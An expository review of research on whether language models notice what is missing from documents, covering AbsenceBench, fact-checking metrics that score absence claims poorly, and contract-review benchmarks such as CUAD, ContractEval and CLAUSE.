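A query can match the keys of an added line, but a removed line has no tokens in the copy and therefore no keys there. Attention weights always sum to 1, so a query with no good match still spreads its attention over the rest of the text. On this account, this is why models find additions easily but miss gaps.

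To test this, Fu and colleagues marked each gap in the copy with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores. The model still had to say which line belonged there.

| Model | No placeholder | "Missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

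Scores rose by 35.7% on average, or about 16 points. The words helped more than the underscores, raising Claude's score on pull requests from 35.7 to 64.9.

Fu and colleagues call this initial evidence for the attention hypothesis. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes the experiment as confirming the mechanism. The experiment doesn't confirm it, because a placeholder also reveals where the gap is. A model can find the placeholder, read the line before it, look up that line in the original and copy what follows. This turns the task into a series of needle searches. A person comparing two 500-line poems by eye would also do much better with the gaps marked, but that wouldn't show that people can't attend to gaps.

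Placeholders also show how many lines are missing. A model that tends to list too many lines could improve its F1 just by stopping at the right number. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* itself points out that a reviewer cannot use placeholders in practice because anyone who knew where to put them would already have the answer.

Putting an identical marker between every pair of lines, whether or not anything is missing there, could separate these explanations. Attention would have a token to match at every gap, but the markers would not reveal where the gaps were. A large improvement would support the attention hypothesis, and no improvement would suggest that the original placeholders helped by showing where lines were missing. The line breaks in the copy are already similar to such markers, which is some reason to expect little improvement.

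The three models were much worse at identifying removed lines than added ones, even when the gaps were marked. Across poetry and pull requests, the "missing line" placeholder raised their average score from 39 to about 60, compared with 96 for added lines. The remaining difference must have other causes, perhaps including how conspicuous the added Harry Potter lines were.

### Later evidence on the mechanism

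Attention can register that something is absent, at least in simple cases. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) examines features, patterns of activity inside a model that researchers can link to particular tokens. Some features activate when two tokens occur together, unless a third is also present. In one example, the token "twitter" draws attention away from another token and suppresses the feature. When active, the feature therefore implicitly encodes the absence of "twitter".

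The researchers looked for these "absence rules" only in a model's first attention layer, and they say the pattern may be rare in ordinary text. A rule about one familiar token is also far simpler than checking hundreds of lines new to the model. The finding still counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that attention cannot represent an absence.

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of AbsenceBench in CTC-Bench, a set of 22 tasks. The model is given numbered sentences from a Project Gutenberg book, then a copy with some sentences deleted, and must identify the missing ones. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 20,000 examples of this task, with inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. They compared ordinary attention with block-sparse attention, which uses less compute. In the block-sparse version, the tokens of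 each sentence attend only to that sentence, while the tokens of the question and answer attend to the whole text.

Block-sparse attention prevents a sentence in the copy from attending to the matching sentence in the original, but this made almost no difference to the scores on this task. This suggests that the model can match the two versions when it writes its answer and does not need to link them as it reads. The evidence is indirect because three quarters of this model's layers use a different mechanism, which Singhal and colleagues left unchanged and which can still carry information between sentences.

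The restriction did matter in X-Absence, a harder version that shuffles the passages in both collections and requires the model to find those with no match in the other collection. When the order is the same, a reader can compare the two versions side by side, so 100 passages take about 100 comparisons. After shuffling, each passage could match any passage in the other collection, so finding the unmatched ones could take up to 10,000 comparisons.

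X-Absence is one of ten CTC-Bench tasks in which the work required grows faster than the length of the text. On these ten, the model's average score with ordinary attention fell from 0.85 at 2,000 tokens to 0.51 at 32,000, compared with a fall from 0.91 to 0.79 on the twelve simpler tasks, which include the ordered version. Block-sparse attention reduced scores on the harder tasks further, by an average of 27% at 2,000 tokens and 66% at 32,000. AbsenceBench always keeps the lines in order, so its scores may overstate how well models would do on a redrafted contract whose clauses have moved.

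### Scores for a later model

The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers 14 models, and its top score is still 71.2. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet from May 2025, as part of a study of whether an AI agent could rebuild published benchmarks from a description. The agent rebuilt AbsenceBench twice, once from the original paper, including its prompts, and once from a structured summary that led to a more general prompt. Both versions used 3,278 items.

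| | Paper's prompts | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry, F1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Numbers, F1 | 100 | 100 |
| Pull requests, F1 | 44.7 | 23.4 |
| Pull requests, share of missing lines found | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| Pull requests, share of listed lines that were missing | 28.8% | 13.4% |

Claude 4 Sonnet almost solved the poetry and numbers tasks without any placeholders. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Fu and colleagues' abstract that models perform poorly because of a "fundamental limitation" of transformers. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Benjelloun and colleagues changed the procedure after a first run in which the model often failed to follow the instructions. They split the work into chunks, added automatic checks and repeated the chunks that failed. With the paper's prompts, this raised the F1 score over all lines from 71 to 96.

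On pull requests, the model found nearly all the missing lines but also listed many that were not missing. A pull request had lost 3.8 lines on average. The model listed 13.1 with the paper's prompts, of which 71% were wrong, and 26.1 with the general prompt, of which 87% were wrong. A false absence is a line reported as missing that is still in the copy. A reader could not tell from an F1 score of 44.7 alone that the model's main problem was false absences rather than missed omissions.

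The paper's prompt tells the model to consider only the changed lines and ignore the surrounding code, which may be why the model listed fewer lines with it. A user who asked the same question in more general terms would have received about twice as many lines to check, most of them still in the copy.

These scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which often work as agents that can run programs. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program can solve AbsenceBench in time proportional to the length of the text. An agent could get a perfect score by running a standard file comparison tool, without reading either version.

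### Gaps with no original to compare

AbsenceBench gives models the original document to compare with the copy, but most reviewers do not have an original. Fu and colleagues therefore warn that the benchmark may overestimate how well models notice gaps in practice, and that a model that solves it might still handle omissions badly. The benchmark also tests only the removal of exact lines, whereas a clinical note can omit a symptom that the patient described in quite different words from those the note would use.

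AbsenceBench also removes lines from the documents, and its prompts say that lines may be missing. It does not measure how often a model would report gaps in a complete copy, or how often a model given a single document would wrongly say that the document lacks something.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests models without giving them an original to compare against, and includes documents with nothing missing. The documents are answer keys, each meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. Researchers gave three models 240 keys in three versions: the correct key, the key with two wrong answers added, and the key with two correct answers deleted. The models had to say which answers to remove and which to add.

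| Model | Added wrong answers caught | Deleted answers restored | Unneeded additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

As in AbsenceBench, the models caught additions far more often than omissions. A simpler explanation than attention here is that the model only has to judge a wrong answer printed in the key, but has to think of a deleted answer before restoring it. This can explain at most part of the difference, because omissions remained harder after the researchers showed the model all the candidate answers and accounted for false alarms. It also doesn't fully apply to AbsenceBench, where the original lists every line that could be missing.

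The largest model restored deleted answers more than twice as often as the other two, but it also proposed over five unneeded additions for each key that was already complete. If the test had not included complete keys, this model would have seemed by far the best of the three at noticing what was missing.

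## Automatic fact-checkers for summaries and how they score absence claims

AbsenceBench and the long-document tests come with answer keys, but a new model-written summary does not. Developers therefore check such summaries with fact-checking metrics, which automatically score whether a source text supports a statement. Most of these metrics look for a passage that supports each statement, and a true absence claim rarely has one.

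### Splitting, retrieving and judging

Many of the tools follow FActScore, a 2023 metric that checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, used its procedure to check what 15 models wrote about nearly 8,000 people, places, products and other subjects. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact.
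2. A search retrieves passages from the source that match each claim.
3. A model judges whether the passages entail the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passages are.

The result is the share of claims that the source supports. If A is the list of claims in the text, then

support score = (number of claims in A that the source supports) / |A|

FActScore has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". Some later tools split "not supported" into "contradicted", when a passage conflicts with the claim, and "unsupported", when the passages neither support nor contradict it.

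Suppose the summary of the mine report includes the sentence "the report never mentions staff turnover", although page 40 gives the share of workers who left last year. The splitter keeps this sentence as one claim, and the search looks for passages about staff turnover. If the search returns page 40, the judge can use it to label the claim contradicted. But page 40 may describe workers "leaving" without using the word "turnover", and the search may return other passages about staff instead. Those passages don't conflict with the claim, so it looks true.

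Now suppose the report doesn't mention turnover. The search again returns passages about staff that don't mention it. The judge gets the same kind of evidence as when the search missed page 40, so it can't distinguish a true absence claim from a false one. A strict judge, which accepts a claim only if a passage entails it, marks both claims unsupported. A lenient judge, which accepts an absence claim if no retrieved passage mentions the topic, marks both supported. The lenient judge makes the same mistake as the models that Min and colleagues tested, which treated a partial list as complete.

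A lenient judge can still be useful if the search is good. In the checklist example from the first section, a model made 135 absence claims, of which 90 were true and 45 false. A strict judge would approve none of them. If the search finds a witness against 80% of the false claims, and a lenient judge always recognises it, the judge rejects 36 claims and approves 99. About 91% of the approved claims are true, compared with 67% of the original 135.

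Absence claims, which are about the document itself, are harder to check than other negative statements. A passage saying that nobody died at a mine last year supports the statement "The mine had no fatal accidents last year." A checker will rarely find a passage that supports "The report never mentions fatal accidents," because few reports list the subjects they leave out.

### What the checkers' instructions say

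Some checkers discard absence claims before checking anything. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft tool that splits text into claims. A model first decides whether each sentence contains anything verifiable. The prompt classifies statements about a lack of information, such as one saying that a dataset has nothing on some subject, as unverifiable. Claimify labels a sentence that contains only such a statement "No verifiable claims" and drops it. When only part of a sentence is verifiable, Claimify keeps that part, so "The report discusses dam safety but never mentions staff turnover" would probably become "The report discusses dam safety". The splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also excludes statements about a lack of information.

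The exclusion makes sense for the answers Metropolitansky and Larson used to test Claimify, which Microsoft's Copilot wrote from web search results. A checker that runs a new search can't establish what the old results lacked. The exclusion makes less sense for a summary of one document, because anyone with the document can check what it lacks. A claim that something is missing from the document also fits the paper's definition of a fact, a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. If a tool like Claimify prepares the bank's summary for checking, a false claim of absence will never be checked.

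*VERISCORE* (2024) is another metric that splits text into claims. It extracts those that describe a single event or state and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. A model applying that definition could reasonably decide that the absence of something from a report is a "state", or that it isn't.

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, scores absence claims but makes it hard for them to pass. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models check replies against the whole document, with no retrieval step. A reply counts as accurate only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support.

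Jacovi and colleagues compared seven sets of instructions for the judges and kept the best one for each. For two of the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the best instructions require a label for every sentence:

- "Supported" requires an excerpt from the document that fully entails the sentence.
- "Contradictory" requires an excerpt that shows the sentence to be false.
- "Unsupported" covers everything else that makes a factual claim.
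- A fourth label covers sentences that need no evidence, such as opinions, greetings and disclaimers.

Some judges are instructed to mark a sentence as supported only if an excerpt from the document entails it. No excerpt can entail "the report never mentions staff turnover", so a judge following this instruction has to mark the sentence unsupported even when it is true. If the report does mention turnover and the judge finds the passage, the label changes to contradictory, but the reply fails under either label. A judge might instead treat the sentence as a disclaimer and pass it without checking the report.

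The judges also make mistakes. On 402 replies that people had graded, Gemini with these instructions passed 56% of the inaccurate ones, and GPT-4o passed 32%. Later in 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with newer judge models and the same requests.

### When silence can't refute a claim

The *LLMpedia* prompt's rule that silence never refutes a claim is sound for positive claims. If an article says a school opened in 1920 and the evidence gives only the school's location, the date could be right or wrong, so "insufficient" is the correct verdict. The rule has a large effect on the results. For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. Counting every insufficient claim as refuted would have raised the refuted share to almost 32%.

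A claim that a document leaves something out is true when the document doesn't mention it. The prompt makes no exception for such claims. If the evidence doesn't mention X, the verdict on "any claim about X" must be "insufficient". The judge therefore can't mark a true statement that the report never mentions turnover as supported, even after reading every page. If the statement is false, the judge can still refute it, because a passage about turnover contradicts it.

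A further safeguard could undo that refutation. When the judge answers "refuted" but its explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", the software changes the verdict to "insufficient". This rule changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts in *LLMpedia*, where such a phrase usually means that the judge has treated missing information as a contradiction. But a judge that found page 40 might explain, "The claim is that the report does not mention turnover, but page 40 does." The software would then cancel a correct verdict. This probably matters little for encyclopedia articles, which seldom describe what a document lacks, but it would matter if someone reused the checker on summaries.

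A sound rule would count an absence claim as supported once a search of the whole document finds nothing, following Min and colleagues' condition for answering "no".

To see how these rules affect a score, suppose a summary makes ten claims. Nine are positive claims that the document supports, and the tenth is "the report never mentions staff turnover". The table applies each checker's published instructions, with a strict judge for the support score. Precision, one of the scores in *LLMpedia*, is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and refuted claims.

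| Score | Tenth claim true | Tenth claim false, judge sees page 40 | Tenth claim false, judge misses page 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Support score after Claimify | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision in *LLMpedia* | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| FACTS Grounding | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only precision can distinguish the true absence claim from the false one, and only if the judge sees page 40 and the software doesn't change the judge's verdict. Without the tenth claim, the summary would score 100% on the first three measures and pass the fourth. A developer who used the support score or FACTS Grounding to choose a model would therefore favour models that never report that something is missing from the document, even when the reader needs to know.

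### Definitions that leave false absences out

A checker can also miss false absences because of how its designers define a hallucination. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a program that detects AI-written peer reviews, and tested whether AI reviews contain more false statements than human ones. They split the reviews of 30 papers from a 2021 machine learning conference into claims and removed the quarter that nobody could check, such as "the document is well-written". Gemini 3 Flash then compared each remaining claim with the paper.

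The human reviews averaged 0.32 hallucinations each, compared with 0.03 to 0.17 for the AI reviews, depending on the model. Duarte and colleagues suggest that the AI reviewers hallucinated less because they engaged with the papers more superficially and made fewer specific claims.

Their example of a hallucination is a false absence: a reviewer writes that the authors have not evaluated a method on open-source language models, although the reviewed paper reports such experiments. But the judge's prompt, which they print in shortened form, gives other kinds of examples: fabricated names, invented methods or datasets, claims that the reviewed paper uses something nonexistent, and wrong values for critical numbers. The prompt also requires the judge to pass any claim that could plausibly come from misunderstanding or reasoning.

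A reviewer who writes that a paper has no experiments on open-source models may have misread a table. The prompt doesn't exclude such false absences, where a reviewer says something is missing that the paper contains, but it gives the judge a good reason to accept them. The counts therefore probably understate false absences in both groups, and they can't show whether people or models make more of them. In manual checks, the judge's verdicts were largely accurate, but the checks wouldn't reveal this undercount if the checkers used the same definition as the judge.

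Human graders have had a similar problem with their categories. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. One of the researchers read the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12. The study used an existing list of hallucination types, and nearly all the errors fell under "miscellaneous". The models seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, or turned one person's opinion into a general fact.

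Hagar and colleagues conclude that existing lists of error types focus on fabrication. A false claim of absence doesn't fabricate anything either, so it would probably have ended up under "miscellaneous" too. The prompt in *LLMpedia* lists eleven types of error, from wrong dates to entities that don't exist, and a false claim of absence fits none of them well.

Neither FACTS Grounding nor *LLMpedia* reports a separate score for absence claims. If absence claims are rare, a model that is right about nearly everything it says a document contains could be wrong about half of what it says is missing, with little effect on its overall score. Measuring the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of claim would require documents with known contents and a set of true and false absence claims about each. Peer reviews are a natural source of such claims, and the HalluPeer benchmark tests fact-checking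 metrics on them.

### Summaries of topics that the documents never discuss

Sometimes the only correct summary is an absence claim. Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *From Single to Multi*, asked language models to summarise what a set of news articles or conversations contained about a particular topic. When the documents contained nothing about it, GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o 44%. Each of these summaries is an invented presence, because it implies that the documents discuss the topic. Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

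When documents do not discuss a topic, a strict support score could rank an off-topic summary above a correct reply. The reply "The documents do not discuss this topic" would score zero because no passage entails it. A summary of general statements could score well if the documents happened to support them, even if none concerned the topic.

This could easily happen in practice. Belém and colleagues had people examine more than 700 points from the models' summaries, and most of the errors were failures to follow the instructions or points that were too generic. A checker can catch such a summary only by comparing it with the request as well as the documents.

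### Facts that a summary leaves out

If the bank's summary said nothing about dam failure, the fact-checker would have no claim to check. The support score divides by |A|, the number of claims the summary makes, so a fact the summary omits cannot affect it. A one-sentence summary that gives the mine's location correctly scores 100%.

To score omissions, let F be the set of facts that a good summary of the document should contain. Then

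coverage = (number of facts in F that the summary contains) / |F|

If F has 20 facts and a summary states five of them and nothing else, its support score is 100% and its coverage is 25%. Adding a sixth fact from F raises coverage to 30% but leaves the support score unchanged. If the model is unsure of that fact, adding it might lower the support score and cannot raise it. Using the support score alone therefore rewards short, cautious summaries. *LLMpedia* acknowledges that its scores do not measure completeness or omission.

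The same thing happens when a model declines to answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated support scores only for replies that gave some information. Claude 3 Haiku came first with 93.4%, but it answered only 73% of the questions. GPT-4o scored 92.3% and answered 95%. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, which gives a reply one point if every claim in it is correct and zero if any claim is wrong or the model declines. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came first on that score.

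FACTS Grounding filters out replies that avoid the question. The same three models judge whether each reply adequately addresses the request, and a reply fails if all three agree that it does not. For example, the filter catches "The company faced challenges in Q3" as a reply to a user who asked why revenue fell. The filter lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

The filter is a poor test for omissions, because the judges are given the request and the reply but not the document. When Jacovi and colleagues added the document, the judges' verdicts matched human ones less well on the measure used to choose between prompts. One request in the public set asks which famous economists a text mentions. If the text named four and a reply listed only two of them, the reply would be fully grounded, and a judge without the text would have no evidence that it was incomplete. Even on their intended question,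 the judges agreed with people on only 67% to 70% of 450 test replies. The published error rates imply that a judge could have scored about 67% by giving every reply the same label.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, measured coverage and false statements separately. They gave AI agents a short overview of a published paper, along with its figures, tables and references, and had them write the full paper. To measure coverage, they listed 10 to 15 things that each section of the original should contain, and a model scored each item from 1 (completely absent) to 5 (fully and accurately described). To measure false statements, a model labelled every claim in the new paper as supported, neutral or contradictory. An agent with access to the original then reviewed those labelled contradictory.

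Across 51 papers, Anthropic's Claude Code averaged up to 3.86 out of 5 for coverage and OpenAI's Codex up to 3.59. But Claude Code made more than ten contradictory claims per paper, compared with about three for Codex. A score for false statements alone would not have shown that Codex covered less.

This labelling is also less likely than a strict support score to penalise true absence claims, because "supported" includes anything that follows logically from the original and "neutral" claims carry no penalty. However, the agent rechecks only claims that the first model labelled contradictory, so it never rechecks a false absence claim that the first model labelled neutral.

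The coverage score is only as reliable as the list it is based on. Miyai and colleagues had a model draft each list from the original paper, then corrected it themselves. This is practical for 51 papers but not for every report a bank receives. Researchers who test AI-written clinical notes face the same problem, and some check each note fact by fact against a fuller record of the visit.

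## Contract review: reporting that a clause is missing

Contract lawyers already work from lists of what to look for in a contract, whereas drawing up a similar list for every report is impractical. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers check each of the seller's contracts for the same points, such as who owns the software and whether a customer can end the contract after the sale. A language model can do the first pass. For each type of clause on the list, it either quotes the clause or reports that the contract has none, which is an absence claim.

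### CUAD and ContractNLI

Most of the research on this task uses the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, which *CUAD* (2021) introduced. It contains 510 commercial contracts from public company filings, some more than a hundred pages long. Its labels cover 41 types of clause that lawyers look for in a review, including caps on liability, non-compete clauses and the choice of governing law. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training highlighted the passages for each type, under the supervision of experienced lawyers. The passages for one type make up about 0.25% of a contract on average.

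If the students highlighted nothing, the correct answer is that the contract has no such clause. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counts 4,182 questions in the test set, 41 for each of 102 contracts. The contract has the clause in 1,244 questions and lacks it in the other 2,938, so an average contract has about 12 of the 41 clauses and lacks about 29.

ContractNLI, another dataset from 2021, has 607 contracts, most of them non-disclosure agreements. The model must decide whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. For example, if the statement is that the recipient may show the information to its accountants, a contract that forbids this contradicts the statement, while a contract that never discusses who may see the information is labelled "not mentioned".

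Some later benchmarks do not require a model to search a contract for a missing clause. *LegalBench* (2023) turned 38 of CUAD's clause types into yes-or-no questions about whether a single clause belongs to a given type, and the answer is yes for half of the clauses. A model can do well on these questions without establishing that a whole contract lacks a clause.

### The rate of false "no related clause" answers

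*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still required models to search the full contract. It tested 19 systems on CUAD's test questions, counting some models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most of these models were out by mid-2025. The prompt told the model to act as a junior legal assistant and gave it the contract with a question such as "On what date is the contract effective?" The model had to return only the sentences that answered the question, or the words "no related clause".

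Liu and colleagues report how often each model gave that reply when the contract did have the clause. They define the rate as a proportion of "test cases", which could mean all the questions or only those with a clause. The highest rate, 30.6%, is more than the share of all questions that have a clause (29.7%), so the rate must be a proportion of the questions with a clause, which is the false-absence rate f.

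Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, never made this error on 1,244 questions, a rate of 0.000. The rate was 0.011 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4, and about 0.07 for GPT-4.1 and its mini version. Qwen3 8B AWQ, a compressed version of a small model, had the highest rate, 0.306 without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues call Gemma's result impressive and write that the model retrieved relevant content in all applicable cases. But a program that quoted the contract's first sentence for every question would also have a rate of zero, because it would never report that a clause was missing. To judge Gemma, a reader needs to know how it answered when the contract did not contain the clause in question.

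The benchmark doesn't report this directly, but its F1 and F2 scores imply it if they pool all the questions. Let TP be the number of questions for which a model quoted the whole highlighted clause, and FP the number for which it quoted something although the contract had no such clause. Then P = TP/(TP + FP) and R = TP/1,244. The definitions of the two scores give

2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R and 5/F2 = 1/P + 4/R

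Subtracting the first from the second gives R = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1). Gemma's F1 was 0.188 and its F2 was 0.246, so R is 0.31 and P is 0.135. Gemma quoted the whole clause for about 385 questions and quoted something for about 2,470 of the 2,938 questions where the contract had no such clause. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Model | Clause present: answered "no related clause" | Clause absent: quoted something | Clause present: quoted all of it |
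|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 84% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 48% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% | 69% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 11.0% | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6% | 6% | 35% |

Gemma rarely reported a clause missing when it was there, mainly because it almost always quoted something. When the clause was there, it usually quoted the wrong passage or only part of the right one. In an average contract, it would return about 24 passages for clauses the contract doesn't have. GPT-4.1 would return about six such passages and wrongly report one clause missing. Qwen3 8B AWQ would return fewer than two and wrongly report nearly four clauses missing.

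Gemma sometimes answered "no related clause", and it was right every time. By the formula for the reliability of absence claims, about 96% of GPT-4.1's claims that a clause was missing and 88% of Qwen3 8B AWQ's were true. These rates are high partly because most of the listed clauses were absent.

A system can also avoid wrong quotations for a clause type by never quoting anything. Tekin tested RoBERTa, an older, much smaller model, which returned a passage only if its score passed the threshold for that clause type. The contracts used to set the thresholds had no example of source code escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a program's code, so the system never returned anything for that type. It made no wrong quotations in the 101 test contracts without such a clause, but it missed all five passages in the one contract that had it. Across all clause types, it quoted something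 for 45.4% of the questions about clauses the contract didn't contain.

Rates for individual clause types are based on few contracts. Only nine of the 41 types are present in at least 30 test contracts and absent from at least 30. Every test contract names its parties, so this test set can't be used to measure how often a model invents them. Tekin's system returned no wrong quotations for the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but with so few cases, its true error rate on such contracts could be as high as about 17%.

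The students may also have missed some clauses when highlighting the contracts. Models that found those clauses would then be marked wrong, as happened with the errors in MMLongBench-Doc's answer key. No lawyer reviewed the errors in Tekin's study, so the share of disputed labels is unknown.

### "Laziness" or failure to find the clause

Liu and colleagues suggest that high rates of false "no related clause" answers may reflect "laziness" or low confidence. The rate alone can't establish this, because several failures lead to the same answer. A model may miss the clause in a long contract, find it but classify it as a different type, or find a plausible match and still give the answer that the prompt specifies for when there is none.

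Reasoning lowered the false-absence rate in all five versions of Qwen3 that were tested with and without it, which looks like an effect of more effort. For Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 24.8% to 11.0%. But the same model's wrong quotations rose from about 6% to 14%, so reasoning may simply have made it more likely to quote.

Without reasoning, the false-absence rate of Qwen3 8B rose from 24.8% to 28.5% in one compressed version and 30.6% in the other, while the rate of wrong quotations stayed at about 6%. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely, so this increase looks more like a loss of ability than of effort.

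Two further tests could separate the explanations. The first would show the model only the paragraph it missed and ask whether it is a clause of the given type, as LegalBench does. If the answer is yes, the model can recognise the clause and must have failed to find it in the full contract. If the answer is no, the problem is the model's understanding of the category.

The second test would repeat the question about the full contract without offering "no related clause" as a reply. If the model then quotes the right passage, it was able to find it the first time. Several models in OneRuler reported numbers missing when the prompt suggested "none" but found them when it didn't. *ContractEval* includes neither test, so "laziness" is one of several guesses.

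### Newer models

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models three times on all 510 CUAD contracts, producing 249,252 answers. They report both errors side by side.

| Model | Clause present: reported absent | Clause absent: reported present | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
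| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash had a quarter of Llama's false-absence rate, but the averages are almost equal. The models differ much more in how readily they report a clause than in how well they tell present clauses from absent ones. A buyer would choose Gemini based on false absences alone, but Llama based on overall accuracy alone, where it scored highest (89.0%) because most of the listed clauses are absent. The prompts and scoring differ from those in *ContractEval*, so the two sets of rates don't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

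The overall rates also average over large differences between types of clause. Among clauses that depend on a number, such as caps on liability, Llama reported 52.8% of those present in the contracts as absent. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, because it included notes on what does not count as each numeric clause, and a model could apply them too strictly.

A more elaborate procedure reduced both errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of a small model, Gemma 4 26B, debate each answer while another copy searched the contract independently. The system could add a clause only if the search and the debate both supported it, and it could not delete a clause that the search had confirmed. On 120 contracts, wrong reports of a clause, which a reader can already see, fell from 15.4% to 8.4%, while false absences fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%.

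### Finding a term that someone removed

All of these tests name the clause to look for, but a lawyer reviewing a draft must also notice when a necessary term is missing. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute over a construction contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee.

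The CLAUSE benchmark consists of contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI with flaws added to them. Gemini 2.0 Flash added the flaws by rewriting passages, using prompts that gave it a role such as compliance officer. Omissions are one of five kinds of flaw and come in two versions. An in-text omission removes or alters language that another part of the contract relies on. A legal omission removes something that the law requires, such as a consumer protection. A Gemini model then discarded the changes it rated too weak. Three researchers checked a quarter of the data and accepted 98.6% of what they checked. The benchmark has 4,609 omissions in 1,452 files.

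The example of an in-text omission that Roy Choudhury and colleagues print is more of a contradiction than a deletion. It comes from a drug promotion agreement that defines a "Detail" as a face-to-face sales presentation and excludes presentations at conventions. The altered version drops "face-to-face" and states that convention presentations count. A reader can quote the new sentence and point to the section it conflicts with. If many of the omissions resemble this one, the benchmark partly measures how well models find contradictions, which is easier because the evidence is in the text.

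In the first test, models were asked whether a contract contained any discrepancy and answered yes or no. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 92% to 96% of the CUAD contracts with omissions, but its accuracy was only 48% to 50%. The published figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered contracts. Like Gemma in *ContractEval*, it rarely missed an omission because it gave the same answer nearly every time. None of the other three models did clearly better than chance on these contracts.

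Some of the low accuracy may come from the scoring, which treats every original contract as free of discrepancies. A long commercial contract may well contain a real one, in which case "yes" is correct but is marked wrong.

In a harder test, the models had to quote each flawed passage and explain what was wrong with it. Without a worked example, the four models missed 59% to 87% of the omissions, depending on the model and dataset. On CUAD, all four missed in-text omissions more often than any other kind of in-text flaw, but the miss rate was only one to four percentage points higher than for the next hardest kind, inconsistent use of terms. Most of the passages the models quoted matched no planted flaw.

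This test is not well suited to true omissions because a quoted passage counts as a match only if it shares a sentence with the altered text. If someone deletes a whole clause, no sentence in the contract contains the problem, so a model could correctly report that the clause is missing and still fail.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that a worked example in the prompt lowered miss rates, but in their table it raised miss rates for omissions in 14 of 16 comparisons. The examples they print illustrate ambiguous wording, which may have led the models to look for that kind of flaw.

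The models in CLAUSE date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. A lack of legal knowledge probably doesn't explain all the misses. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) masked one clause in each contract, described a dispute whose outcome depended on it, and asked models to reconstruct it. In one comparison, showing the models the rest of the contract raised their accuracy by only 7.3 percentage points, to 61%. Models therefore often have a fair idea of what a missing term would say once they are told that one is missing, but CLAUSE doesn't tell them which term to look for.

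### What a lawyer can check after each error

When a model quotes a passage for a clause that the contract doesn't have, the lawyer can read the passage and reject it. This takes little time for one passage, but more for the 14 or so that Gemini 2.5 Pro would return for an average contract. Neither *ContractEval* nor Tekin measured how long this takes. Lawyers may also accept a wrong passage. Yadav and Gurugubelli warn that if a reviewer misses an invented cap on liability, the client may rely on it for months.

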